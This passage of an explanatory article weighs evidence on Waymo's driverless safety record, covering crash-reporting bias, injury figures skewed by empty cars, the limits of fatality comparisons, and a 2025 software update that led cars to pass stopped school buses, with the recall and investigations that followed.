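Companies must report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged that 21.6 per cent of the 736 crashes in their sample, which covers all companies, were or might be reportable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the resulting count for Waymo's driverless cars at 64. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar standard to a comparable set of reports, and it judged 26.8 per cent reportable, compared with Teoh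 and colleagues' 21.6 per cent. If Waymo's driverless count were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be 60 per cent instead of 68, which would noticeably weaken the result but not overturn it.

The companies also write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Using the companies' descriptions, Jang's model classified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Human readers might do better, but a safety claim should be based where possible on measured facts, such as contact points and airbag deployment.

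Empty cars lower the injury figures for driverless cars. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes had no passenger in the car. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount. This is a good answer for crash rates, but it doesn't show how well the car protects its passengers.

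The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with recent human-driven models. Injury claims were still 90 per cent lower for Waymo's cars. The company was involved in that study too. Independent researchers cannot make similar comparisons for Waymo's competitors because those firms do not publish their mileage.

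None of this establishes how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. At the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, a death rate no higher than theirs. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Its published comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow, so a low average crash rate there is little evidence of how safely its cars would drive in their first Boston winter. Results varied even among the cities IIHS studied, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had only just started and the sample was small.

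### A fault that arrived with an update

By July 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles. On 20 August the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, a car using the new predictions sometimes stopped for a school bus, classified itself as blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

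The first known case was on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo says it evaluates every release before deployment, so its tests either left out this situation or failed to reveal the fault.

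More ordinary driving would have been an inefficient way to find the fault. If the new software failed at one school bus in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. That could take a very long distance on the road, but a tester could stage all 3,000 in simulation before release. Counting crashes would not have revealed the fault, because nobody was hit.

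The violations continued after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January. One of the later violations had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The car would have passed a safety test that covered only the driving software and assumed the remote assistant always answered correctly. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the human rate of such violations isn't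 zero either.

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo says it has improved the software further and has received no citations since March 2026. The strength of that evidence depends on how many school buses its cars meet, but Waymo has said only that they meet thousands a week. If they met 2,000 a week for ten weeks without a violation, the failure rate would probably be below 0.015 per cent, or about one in 6,700. However, a lack of citations doesn't show that there were no violations, because a citation requires a camera or a witness. Waymo found the first known violation through its own monitoring, and no citation was issued for it.
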